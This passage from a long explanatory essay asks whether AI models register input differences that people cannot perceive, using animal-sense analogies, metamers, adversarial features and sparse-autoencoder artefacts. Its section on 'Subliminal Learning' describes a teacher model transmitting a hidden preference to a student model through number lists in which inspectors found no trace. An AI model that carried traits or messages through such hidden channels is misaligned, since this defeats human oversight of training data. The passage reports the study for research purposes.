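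The opposite error is also possible. If the experimenter removes the solutions for the final test, the scene looks different to a bee that learned with tinted drops, and it may fail at a task it has mastered. Brebner and colleagues therefore recommend a separate quinine control in every experiment.

Computer screens cause similar trouble. A standard monitor refreshes 60 times a second, which looks steady to people. Honeybees can detect flicker at up to about 200 flashes a second, so they would see flicker even on a gaming monitor that refreshes 144 times a second.

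Data sets for AI models can contain hidden cues of the same sort:

| Hidden difference | How it could give the answer away | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | One group of images went through an extra round of saving, which left faint block patterns | Start from the original files and process both groups identically |
| Scanner settings | One group of patients mostly attended a hospital with a particular machine | Test within one machine and one hospital |
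| Tokenisation | One version of a text splits into more tokens, or splits in different places | Match the tokens as well as the words |
| Source | One group of passages came from a website with its own formatting or habits of style | Test on sources that are absent from the training data |

Biologists can check for these cues by measuring the reflected light with a spectrophotometer, and AI researchers can inspect the stored pixel values, file histories and token sequences. These checks are necessary because looking harder at the inputs will not reveal the cues. AI researchers can also train a simple classifier on only the suspected cues. If file size alone predicts which member of a pair is which, for example, they need to rebuild the pairs.

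### Getting the direction right

Most experiments with model metamers start from inputs that the network confuses, whereas a search for dimensions that humans lack starts from inputs that people confuse. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, produced the noise-like images that people could not sort into categories. They accepted a match only if it was far closer than the matches between random pairs of training examples and the network classified both images the same way.

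The result held for the late layers of all ten standard vision networks tested. It also held for two speech networks when listeners picked the spoken word from 793 possibilities.

Feather and colleagues had good reason to ask people what they recognised rather than whether two images looked identical. People can use any part of the visual system to spot a difference, including in details that are irrelevant to recognising objects. A network trained only to recognise objects does not need to preserve those details, so almost any network would have failed a same-or-different test. The test's sensitivity is an advantage in the reverse experiment, because if people cannot find any difference between two images, no conscious judgement they make about the images can depend on one.

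The team also used adversarial training, which trains networks on images with small changes designed to mislead them. This made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the networks did. How well other networks recognised a network's metamers was a good predictor of how well people did, which suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. The features it detects may be equally specific, so it is worth testing a candidate dimension on several independently trained networks.

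Later work supports this advice. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* generated each image by cycling through several networks, so that it would be a metamer for all of them. With groups of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, even metamers from late layers stayed recognisable. Groups of standard vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, did not produce recognisable metamers. However, the paper used other networks to measure recognisability, so the result is only indirect evidence about people.

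In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) used 15 families of vision networks to predict activity in two areas of the human visual cortex. They made 9,000 images, each designed to preserve the predictions of one family, and tested them on all the others. They scaled the error so that 0 means identical predicted responses and 1 is the average difference between two unrelated images. The error averaged 0.09 in the family used to make an image and 0.41 in the other families. An image that matched for one family was therefore often a poor match for another, even though all the models had learned to predict the same brain recordings.

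Linear algebra shows what a search in the right direction would look like. For very small changes to its input, a network behaves approximately like a matrix, its Jacobian. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* uses this approximation to count the independent directions of small change that leave a network's activations almost the same. If the input has d numbers and the Jacobian has rank r, there are d − r such directions. With ten input numbers and a rank of seven, there are three. These directions form a local version of the null space in colour vision.

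To find a dimension that humans lack, researchers first need the null space of the human observer, which is the set of input changes that people cannot detect. They then need a direction within it that the network's Jacobian does not map to zero, meaning a change that does affect the network's representation. Nobody can write down the matrix that describes how people respond to small changes in photographs or prose, so the search has to include human participants.

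*MAME*, published in a journal in August 2026, comes closest. The researchers ran 1,000 photographs through a vision network and found the main independent directions in which statistics of its activations varied. They then altered photographs along these directions and tested whether eight participants could notice. In each trial, a participant saw an original and an altered image in random order, then saw one of them again and had to say which it was. The next alteration was smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake.

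This rule settles at the point where the chance of two correct answers in a row is 50%. If p is the chance of one correct answer, then p² = 0.5, so p is about 0.707. People therefore still answer correctly about 71% of the time at the method's boundary, compared with 50% for guessing. To obtain human metamers, researchers would have to make the changes smaller and run an equivalence test on the results.

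Participants were least sensitive to changes based on the network's first layer. Near the centre of vision, the change had to reach about 51 standard deviations before people noticed it, compared with 0.5 for a middle layer and 0.2 for a late one. The researchers warn that these units are not directly comparable between layers, but four measures of image similarity gave the same ranking. Early layers may therefore be a good place to look for visual differences that a network registers and people miss. Participants saw each image for only a fifth of a second and never looked straight at it, so they would probably notice more with unlimited time.

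The *MAME* method needs access to the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the activations. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement with an evolutionary algorithm that proposes images, keeps the best and varies them. In one version, it searches for images that stay close to a reference image but change a chosen unit's activation as much as possible. In an adversarially trained network, the resulting changes were large and visibly meaningful. Closeness in pixels is a poor substitute for human judgement, and a future version could use people's responses instead.

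### Patterns that classifiers use and people hardly notice

Tiny changes to a photograph can make a network confidently misclassify it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these changes often manipulate real patterns in photographs that predict the correct category but mean nothing to people. Many researchers had previously seen such adversarial examples as a malfunction.

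They define a feature f as a function that assigns a number to an image x. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E means the average over the data. A useful feature is robust if it still agrees with the label, on average, after the most damaging small change δ that the researchers allow:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

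Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.3, but a small change to the pixels can always lower it by 1. The average then falls to −0.7, so the feature is useful but not robust.

To test whether such features are enough for classification, the team altered each training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen category, then labelled the image with that category. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", so the collection would look mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on these images still correctly classified 63.3% of the unaltered test photographs in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten categories, compared with 95.3% after normal training.

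The alterations might have leaked a little visible information about the new category, and a follow-up analysis found that this could account for a small part of the accuracy. To address this, the team ran a second version of the experiment in which all images from one category got the same wrong label, so that every dog, for example, was labeled a cat. A network that learned from the visible shapes would then label ordinary dogs as cats. Accuracy was still 43.7%, far above the 10% expected from guessing.

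*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of network weights. A bug could make a network separate two images that look the same to people even if the network has not detected any general property of images. Testing the pairs on a second, separately trained network helps to tell the two kinds of example apart.

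The experiment did not test whether people could see the patterns. The definition of a robust feature depends on which changes the researchers allow, not on what people perceive, and Ilyas and colleagues argued that people would miss the patterns because the changes were small. In the same year, *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could often anticipate the labels machines gave to adversarial images, including ones that resembled television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputed this in 2020, reporting that agreement between people and networks fell nearly to chance after controlling for which images and possible answers were used. Many of these images also looked far stranger than a photograph with a few faint changes.

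Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested the faint changes on people. They showed participants two versions of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked a question such as which looked more like a cat. The photograph did not have to contain a cat. The team had altered one version to push networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Even when no pixel value changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, people chose the version that the networks would favour 52% of the time. A network not used to make the images chose that version 85.3% of the time.

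In one control, the team changed the question from "cat" to "truck" and people's choices changed accordingly, so people were not simply picking the clearer image. In another, one photograph had the adversarial pattern and the other had its mirror image, which has the same strength but no longer lines up with the picture. People still tended to choose the photograph with the unflipped pattern.

An effect this small is easy to miss. If true accuracy is 52%, an experiment with 200 trials will fail to detect the effect more than nine times out of ten. A researcher who stopped at 104 correct responses out of 200 would have concluded that people were insensitive to the patterns. An 80% chance of detecting the effect requires nearly 5,000 trials. Veerabadran and colleagues had almost 400 participants in each of their main experiments.

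These patterns are not a clear example of a dimension that humans lack, because people do respond to them, though more weakly than networks do. The experiment also measured whether the patterns influence category judgements, and people may see the alterations clearly but regard them as noise.

### Sex from retinas and recorded race from X-rays

Medical images provide more practical examples. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina with an AUC of 0.97, which surprised eye specialists. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

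Two years later, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) noted that nobody had yet replicated the result. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) then replicated it, with an AUC of 0.93 on photographs from UK Biobank, a large health study. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) also replicated it, with an AUC of 0.80 on a more varied group of patients.

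Korot and colleagues also tested their network on 252 photographs taken at an eye hospital with a different camera. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. Much of the fall came from patients with disease around the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. The network was right for 69.4% of them and 85.4% of the others. These results suggest that the network uses the area around the fovea, and make it unlikely that the original result depended entirely on the camera.

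People could see some of the information. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work that measured known features of the retina, such as the angles of blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. A simple statistical model using these measurements reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. Women's discs were more oval on average, and one of the arteries ran closer to the fovea. Specialists could see these features but had not learned to combine them. Researchers have since tried to teach people the cues.

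Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks could predict the race patients had reported from X-rays and other scans. The researchers treat race as a social and political category, not as a biological one, which makes the result harder to explain. They tried to predict it from possible confounds alone:

| Information available | AUC for recorded race |
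|---|---|
| X-ray images | 0.91–0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

The networks also performed well within groups of patients with similar body mass index, among patients with no recorded disease, and on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. They remained accurate after the coarse structure was filtered out, even when people could see no anatomy in the filtered images. In most cases, they were almost as accurate with one ninth of the image as with the whole. The signal seems to be spread throughout the image, and Gichoya and colleagues could not identify it.

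These checks make the listed confounds poor explanations, but they cannot rule out a combination of many small differences or something nobody recorded. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) examined more than half a million heart ultrasound videos and concluded that confounding variables contribute to such predictions. The role of confounders may differ between types of scan.

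The evidence about people is weaker than the evidence about the networks. Gichoya and colleagues describe a widely held but tacit belief among radiologists that identifying a patient's race from medical images is almost impossible, and Korot and colleagues note that retina specialists cannot readily tell sex from a retinal photograph. Neither statement is a substitute for testing specialists who have practised with feedback on thousands of images. Radiologists seldom have a reason to guess a patient's race, so they may never have tried to learn.

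### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" language model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that did not fit a strict numerical format and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference did not show this change, so training on numbers in general does not explain it.

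The researchers found nothing about owls when they inspected the lists, and language models asked to detect the hidden trait also failed. But the preference generally did not pass from teacher to student unless both started from the same base model, meaning the same network before the extra training.

The team also proved a result that helps explain this. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. The signal in the numbers, which most other models fail to read just as people do, may therefore be a trace of how one particular network changed rather than a meaning that any sufficiently sensitive reader could detect.

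## Checking that the dimension is real and that the model uses it

If a feature reliably separates passages that readers confuse, the model's activations contain information about the difference, but the later layers may not use it to produce the output. Animals also don't need every sense for every task. Manx shearwaters learn the angle of the Earth's magnetic field at their nest and use it to find the colony again after their first migration. Yet *Homing shearwaters don’t need magnetic sense to navigate* (University of Oxford, 2026) reports that the birds can home without a magnetic sense. A biologist who had proved that they sense the field could easily have overestimated its role in their homing.

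A direction that an algorithm finds may be an artifact of the algorithm. An SAE, for example, will produce a dictionary of features from any large set of activations, even those of an untrained network. Researchers therefore have to show both that a candidate feature reflects something the model learned and that the model's output depends on it. Biologists have addressed similar doubts by altering an animal's sense organ and observing its behavior.

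### Iron in the balance organ

Crustaceans sense which way is down with small sacs that contain grains of sand. The grains shift under gravity and bend sensory hairs. *Adaptive Changes in the Vestibular System of Land Snail* explains that a crayfish loses its grains when it moults and has to replace them. In the 1890s Alois Kreidl gave moulting crustaceans iron filings to use instead of sand.

According to Ernst Mach's account, which Keeley quotes, when Kreidl held an electromagnet near an animal and switched on the current, it immediately turned its back away from the magnet and moved its eyes to match, as if gravity were pulling it towards the magnet. Tilting a crustacean by hand would also have tilted the scene it saw and shifted its weight on its legs, whereas the magnet pulled only on the iron. The animal also turned in the direction that the theory predicted, which is stronger evidence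 than a mere disturbance would have been.

Kreidl also removed the sacs from some animals and varnished over their eyes. These animals tumbled head over heels and lay on their backs or sides without preference. Animals with only their eyes covered did not. An animal without its sacs that could still see might have stayed upright, much as Jurine's horseshoe bat used sight to make up for lost hearing.

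Mice have two cone pigments, and the gene for one of them is on the X chromosome. In 2007 Gerald Jacobs and colleagues reported that they had engineered mice in which some X chromosomes carried the gene for a human pigment sensitive to longer wavelengths. Females with one chromosome of each kind had both versions of this pigment in their retinas, and they could learn to distinguish colours that ordinary mice confuse. The mice had inherited no new neural wiring, so the added pigment made the difference.

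The experiment shows that a mouse's brain can use such a signal, not that mice normally do. Similarly, researchers who add a direction to a model's activations and see the output change have learned that later layers respond to the direction, but the model may seldom produce it on its own. Removing a feature that an ordinary input has activated gives better evidence of normal use.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

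In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence about a model's internals by the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Their main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | Whether the model represents or computes refusal there |
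| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changes here affect refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new prompts |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that the model answered, which change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused refusal on this prompt | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

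Let h stand for the activations at a layer and y for the output. Association means that knowing h improves a prediction of y:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

An intervention sets the activations to a chosen value, h̃, and compares the result with the model's usual behaviour:

p(y | do(h := h̃)) compared with p(y)

A dimension can be real without the model using it. Suppose an early layer detects violent vocabulary, which triggers refusal by a route that bypasses h but also leaves a trace in h. A probe on h will predict refusal well, but changing h will not affect refusal.

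A discrimination test is an intervention on the input. It can show that a difference between two passages causes a feature to change, but it provides no evidence about whether the feature affects the output.

Counterfactual questions, the highest rung, seem easier to answer for a model than for an animal, because researchers can run a network again on the same prompt with one activation changed but can't make a pigeon fly home twice from the same moment. Joshi and colleagues argue that such a question is still incomplete until somebody specifies what stays fixed. Removing a feature while later layers adjust to its absence may give a different answer from removing it while holding some of those layers at their old values.

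An intervention can show that a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour without showing that it is necessary. For example, if adding a direction makes a model refuse, the model may still ordinarily refuse through a different mechanism.

Researchers often describe their results in stronger terms than this. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could interpret about half as claiming more than the method supported. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and the team admits that the use of these verbs may only reflect the conventions of the field.

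### Two iron filings

Several explanations often fit the same evidence. Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses an equivalence class if the available experiments can't distinguish them. In their example, two iron filings seem identical when someone looks at them, weighs them or picks them up, but one is magnetised. A magnet would reveal the difference, but for someone without one, the filings are in effect metamers.

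SAEs run into this problem because the same activations can be rebuilt from different features. Suppose a layer stores the amount of speech and the amount of music in a recording, and that these are 3 and 1. Another dictionary could store their sum, 4, and their difference, 2. Halving 4 + 2 gives back the 3, and halving 4 − 2 gives back the 1, so both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. In general, if r turns the activations x into features and q turns them back, any reversible remixing a leaves the reconstruction unchanged:

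q(r(x)) = (q∘a)(a⁻¹∘r(x))

A researcher who happened to get the second dictionary might take "speech plus music" for an alien feature.

The sparsity penalty helps choose between them. For a recording of speech alone, with values 3 and 0, the first dictionary uses one active feature and the second uses two. But if speech and music almost always occur together in equal amounts, the second dictionary is sparser, because the difference is nearly always zero. Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse dictionaries can satisfy the training objective about equally well, so a good score does not show that an SAE has found the right one.

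More varied data can narrow the choice. Some of the same researchers developed a sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of inputs that differ in an unknown number of concepts. They proved that, under stated assumptions, it recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. But it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the data. Researchers with a candidate dimension therefore need inputs in which that dimension varies while its nearest neighbours stay the same. The matched pairs from a discrimination test can provide these.

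Other researchers, including Neel Nanda, favour a more pragmatic standard and judge a method by whether it succeeds on well-chosen practical tasks. This standard suits someone who wants to control a model, because a blend of speech and music may steer it well enough. It is too weak to establish that a model has a dimension people lack, because that depends on which description is right, and a blend of two familiar properties can easily look like a new one.

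### A procedure for testing use

A test of whether a model uses a candidate feature could go as follows:

1. Choose an output to measure, and predict before the experiment how the feature should affect it.
2. Remove the feature on ordinary inputs that activate it, then amplify it on the same inputs.
3. Make changes of equal size along random directions, along other active features and along the nearest known concepts.
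4. Remove only the part of the candidate that the known concepts do not account for.
5. Repeat the test on new data, with SAEs trained from new random starting points ("seeds"), and on a second model.

In symbols, an SAE's reconstruction of the activations x is:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ is the feature's strength on this input. The researcher removes the feature by subtracting zᵢdᵢ from the activations, or doubles it by adding zᵢdᵢ, and then lets the model compute the remaining layers.

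Random directions are a necessary but weak control. In a layer with 4,096 activations, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 1/64 with any given direction that the model uses, where 1 means identical. Almost any direction learned from real activations will therefore have a larger effect than a random one. Other features that are active on the same input are a stronger control.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used a control of this kind. They multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix that converts a model's final activations into scores for possible next tokens, which predicts which tokens the feature should promote. They then selected features whose predicted tokens formed a coherent group, such as "http", "HTTP" and "https". In each layer they tested in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they removed 100 of these features, one at a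 time. For comparison, they removed a feature of equal size that was active at the same position but whose predicted tokens did not form a coherent group.

Across 16 sets of tests, removing the selected feature changed the score of its predicted token more than removing the comparison feature did in 88–100% of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the selected feature and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the comparison feature. If no other score changes, a shift of 0.8 roughly doubles or halves a token's odds, while a shift of 0.02 changes them by about 2%.

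This is good evidence that the models use these features. It is less informative about the comparison features, because Liu and Deng measured the effect on a token those features would not be expected to affect. They also tested each selected feature on the prompt that activated it most strongly, where its effect should be unusually large. On average, only about a quarter of features in the Gemma models passed the test for a coherent group of tokens, and a feature with no human counterpart might well be among those that failed. As Liu and Deng point out, some features may instead affect where the next layer gets its information. An experiment that measured one token could miss this effect.

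In a hypothetical example, a researcher has a candidate feature that predicts when the model will output a comma, but only in some passages. She collects 2,000 new positions where the feature is active and the model gives a comma an average probability of 30%. The nearest known concept is "item in a list". She scales every removal except the last to the same size.

| What she removes | Average probability of a comma | Change in percentage points |
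|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 0 |
| The candidate | 18% | −12 |
| A random direction (average of 100) | 29.5% | −0.5 |
| Another active feature (average of 100) | 27% | −3 |
| "Item in a list" | 20% | −10 |
| The part of the candidate perpendicular to "item in a list" | 26% | −4 |

The candidate has 24 times the effect of a random direction and four times that of an ordinary active feature, so the model uses it. But the part that does not overlap with the familiar concept lowers the probability by only 4 points, about as much as an ordinary feature, so most of what looked new was a list detector. If the non-overlapping part had lowered the probability by 10 points, she would have had a reason to continue.

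She would next train five more SAEs with different seeds and look for a feature with nearly the same direction in each. If only one of the five contains it, the candidate may be an artifact of training. To test a second model, she can check whether one of its features activates on the same passages and has the same effect on commas. She cannot compare directions between the two models because they do not share a coordinate system.

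A failure in the second model would not prove that the first result was false. Biologists also have to repeat tests across species, because a result in one species may not hold in another. Animal Navigation Lab's *How migratory animals find their way* (2026) reports that red admiral butterflies showed no evidence of a magnetic compass under the conditions of one recent experiment, and did not respond to shifts of their internal clock the way monarch butterflies do. The monarch's methods of navigation may be real without being general. A feature found in only one model could still be a dimension that the model has and people lack, but it would be weak evidence about models in general.

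Removing a feature may also change nothing because the model has another way to get the same result. A researcher who suspects this should test inputs that lack the other cues.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Some of the strongest evidence that SAE features can mislead comes from networks with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the weights of Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They randomised all the weights in one version and kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the input, in another. They also used the models as they were before training began.

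The team trained SAEs on each version and sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model described each feature, then had to pick out passages with the right tokens highlighted. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were often similar too.

A further control helps to explain this. The researchers gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so words no longer had consistent representations, and scores fell close to chance. A random network scrambles the same word in much the same way each time, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word, and a language model can easily describe that feature, even though the network has learned nothing about the word.

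Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features were becoming more abstract. In random networks the features tended to respond to one or a few tokens and did not become more complex with depth.

In some settings, the standard scores do separate trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues found a clearer difference in their smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found one in single-layer models. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language may be a special case, because most words and topics are rare and text is therefore sparse before a network processes it, while a useful chess concept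 such as a fork need not be rare.

These results show that a high average score cannot rule out that the features of trained models are artefacts, although they do not show that the features are artefacts. The gap was narrowest in the larger models, which are more interesting for this search. Anyone who collects unlabelled features should also run the whole search on a randomised copy of the model. If the trained model yields 400 candidates and the random copy yields 380, the count is no evidence of unfamiliar concepts. The *RumiFold* comparison of trained and untrained SAEs, described earlier, is a different control because it tests what the SAE learned, not what the model learned.

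Interventions can help here because a random network has no competent behaviour to disrupt: it predicts the next token very poorly whether or not its activations are changed. Removing a feature would still alter some of its outputs, so the test has to measure something that the trained model does well.

### Features of the activations

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues more generally that methods that study one layer's activations in isolation are likely to find "features of the activations", which help to describe the statistical pattern in those activations. Researchers want "features of the model", which the model's computations use. SAEs and older methods that look for the main directions of variation are both open to this objection.

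Suppose that long words and numerals usually appear together in a model's training text because both are common in scientific writing. A single feature for both would describe the activations compactly. But the later layers might use word length to predict vocabulary and numerals to predict units of measurement. The combined feature would then not correspond to any step in the model's computation, and a researcher might struggle to label it.

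Removing the combined feature would still change the output, because it would remove information about both word length and numerals. An intervention can therefore succeed on a feature that the model does not represent as a single unit. To expose the blend, the researcher would need to test passages with long words but no numerals, and passages with numerals but no long words, and find that the effects differ.

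Apollo Research mentions methods that take account of how the model computes. A transcoder learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input, and an end-to-end SAE learns features that preserve the model's final output. Both make it less likely that a feature is included only because it describes the activations. The problem of equivalence classes remains, because different sets of features can also reproduce the same computation.

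### Features that switch off

A feature is a poor candidate dimension if small, irrelevant changes to the input switch it off. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* by adding adjectives to nouns. If SAE features combined like items in a bag, "yellow shovel" should activate the features for "shovel" plus some for "yellow".

The team built 200 sequences, each with a noun and up to five adjectives, and recorded the features active on the noun itself. They calculated the share of the original features that disappeared:

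lost share = features active before but not after ÷ features active before

If "shovel" activated 50 features and 15 of them were inactive for "yellow shovel", the lost share would be 30%. In the experiment, the share was typically 20% to 60%, and it rose as the team added adjectives. The pattern was broadly similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Some of this loss may be less serious than it sounds. In the middle layers of the small model that the team examined most closely, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may already have used the information. About 80% of these previously active features were near zero on the noun when they disappeared, which suggests that the signal had faded rather than been actively suppressed. An SAE with a fixed number of active features must also drop one whenever it adds another, whatever the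 model is doing.

Bolik and colleagues considered two other explanations, but neither seemed sufficient. Adding an adjective might disturb features whose directions are not quite perpendicular, or a specific feature for yellow tools might replace a more general one. SAEs designed to reduce the second problem showed much the same losses.

The lost features received slightly lower scores for their automatic descriptions than the features that survived. Bolik and colleagues suggest that some of the lost features may contribute to what the model does later rather than follow an easily described pattern in the input. They call this weak evidence. A feature that is unstable and hard to describe might be an artefact of the SAE, or it might be part of something for which people have no concept.

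A researcher can reduce the ambiguity by recording a feature's value before the SAE's threshold makes it "active" or "inactive". She can also test several paraphrases of each pair of passages and keep the candidate only if the difference is consistent across them. Adding adjectives to nouns is a narrow test, and the same features might be more stable under other changes.

### The search for a magnetic sense

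Biologists have spent over a century on a similar problem. In 1898 the ornithologist Fritz Braun rejected the idea of a magnetic sense in birds, arguing that people, who lack such a sense, could not form a theory of it. Nimpf and Keays (2022), in *Myths in magnetosensation*, consider his objection short-sighted but grant that the experiments are unusually hard to design. Experimenters cannot feel a stray magnetic field the way they could hear a stray noise in a study of hearing, and the sensor could be anywhere in the animal, because magnetic fields pass through the whole body.

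Behavioural experiments established that robins can sense magnetic fields. Caged robins become restless in the migration season and hop in the direction they would otherwise fly. In 1965 Friedrich Merkel and Wolfgang Wiltschko reported that changing the magnetic field around the cage changed this direction. Later work showed that robins use the angle between the field and the ground, not the field's north–south polarity. Researchers now use coils with two sets of windings as a null control. Opposite currents in the two sets cancel the magnetic fields, but the coils still heat up as they would in the real test.

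The search for the sensor has gone much less well. In 2003 a team reported nerve cells containing tiny iron crystals at six places in the skin of pigeons' upper beaks, and later proposed that birds in general had this system. David Keays and colleagues tried to confirm the finding in a study published in 2012. They examined about 250,000 slices of tissue from more than 200 pigeons, according to Science News' *Pigeon navigation finding called off-course*.

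They found iron-rich cells easily, but some birds had about 200 and others more than 100,000, which would be strange for a sense organ. They tested over 2,500 of the cells with stains that mark neurons, and fewer than 0.1% matched. About 95% matched markers for macrophages, immune cells that take up iron when they digest old red blood cells. The original team had correctly found iron in the cells but misidentified their function. This did not weaken the evidence from the robins' behaviour.

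Nimpf and Keays describe a later mistake that simple physics could have caught. In the mid-2010s, another team reported that a protein complex with 40 iron atoms worked as a compass. Even if all the atoms lined up, the energy of the complex in the Earth's field would be about 1 × 10⁻²⁵ joules, about 40,000 times less than the energy of random thermal motion. The magnetism in the samples most likely came from laboratory contamination. Magnetic dust from glassware and blades can mislead researchers in this field, just as SAE artefacts can mislead researchers searching for new features in a model.

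Another theory is that the compass is in the eye. When light strikes proteins called cryptochromes, it can create pairs of molecules whose chemistry depends on the surrounding magnetic field. Laboratory experiments have shown such an effect in a bird cryptochrome, though at 30 millitesla, about 600 times the strength of the Earth's field. Genetic studies of fruit flies also supported the theory, because the flies seemed to respond to magnetic fields only if they had a working cryptochrome.

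In 2023 Bassetto and colleagues tried to reproduce the fly behaviour. They tested 97,658 flies in a maze with two arms and another 10,960 in a climbing task, and found no effect of magnetic fields. They concluded that many, and perhaps all, of the earlier positive results were false. The fly behaviour may not exist, despite a plausible mechanism and apparently successful genetic interventions, whereas in the beak dispute the behaviour was well established and only the proposed sensor was wrong. If flies don't sense magnetic fields, removing their genes could not have revealed how such a sense works.

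The evidence from flies does not settle the question for birds. In *A global screen for magnetically induced neuronal activity in the pigeon brain*, Nordmann, Balay and colleagues (2025) mapped activity throughout the brain and found that magnetic stimuli activated areas connected with balance, even in darkness. They propose that the sensor is in the semicircular canals, which anatomists once assigned to hearing. As a bird turns its head, the magnetic field could induce a small voltage in the fluid there. Keays, who worked on the study, thinks that pigeons have a "dark compass" in the inner ear and that other studies point to a light-dependent one in the visual system (LMU Munich's *Pigeons detect magnetic fields through their inner ear*).

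In May 2026 macrophages came up again, this time as the proposed sensor. Lisowski and colleagues (2026), in *Homing pigeon navigation relies on superparamagnetic macrophages under overcast conditions*, argue that iron-rich macrophages in the liver let pigeons find magnetic direction. The team screened the eyes, beak, brain, spleen and liver, and found by far the strongest magnetic response in the liver, where the macrophages lie close to nerve fibres (Max Planck Society's *Pigeons navigate using magnetic sensors in their livers*).

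The team then trained 34 pigeons to fly home over about 12 miles and injected roughly half of them with a drug that kills macrophages. On an overcast day, the untreated birds were home within 70 minutes, while the treated birds wandered and did not return until the sun came out on another day (Smithsonian magazine's *How Do Pigeons Find Their Way Home?*). Treated birds navigated normally in sunshine, which makes it less likely that the drug had simply made them too ill to fly home.

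Critics quoted in Scientific American's *A new study says homing pigeon livers act like compasses* are unpersuaded. Pascal Malkemper, who studies magnetic sensing in mole rats, suggests that the drug may have agitated the birds and sees "no causality" in the evidence. "No causality" seems too strong, because the experiment did intervene. The better objection is that the drug may have changed something besides the magnetic sense. Joe Kirschvink, a geobiologist, adds that sunny days also affect birds' motivation, which weakens the control. Earlier studies had concluded that the iron in macrophages barely responds to a field as weak as the Earth's.

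The team says it does not know how the cells would detect the field or which nerves would carry the signal. Thorsten Ritz, whose research supports a compass in the eyes of songbirds, thinks both mechanisms could be real (National Geographic's *How do pigeons sense Earth's magnetic field?*, 2026). As of late 2026, it is well established that birds have a magnetic sense, but not where in the body it is located.

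Kreidl's experiment suggests a more direct test. Researchers could alter the magnetic field around pigeons under heavy cloud and see whether untreated birds change direction to match while treated birds do not. If so, the drug's other effects would be a much less likely explanation.

The same design works for a model because it tests behaviour and mechanism together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives a comma a 30% probability after one version of a passage and 20% after a version that differs only along the candidate dimension. The researcher removes the candidate feature from both runs. If the gap shrinks from 10 points to 1, but stays near 10 when she instead removes other features of equal size, she has evidence that the model responds to the difference and that this feature carries most of the effect to the output.

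## How human labels mislead, and how to test a label

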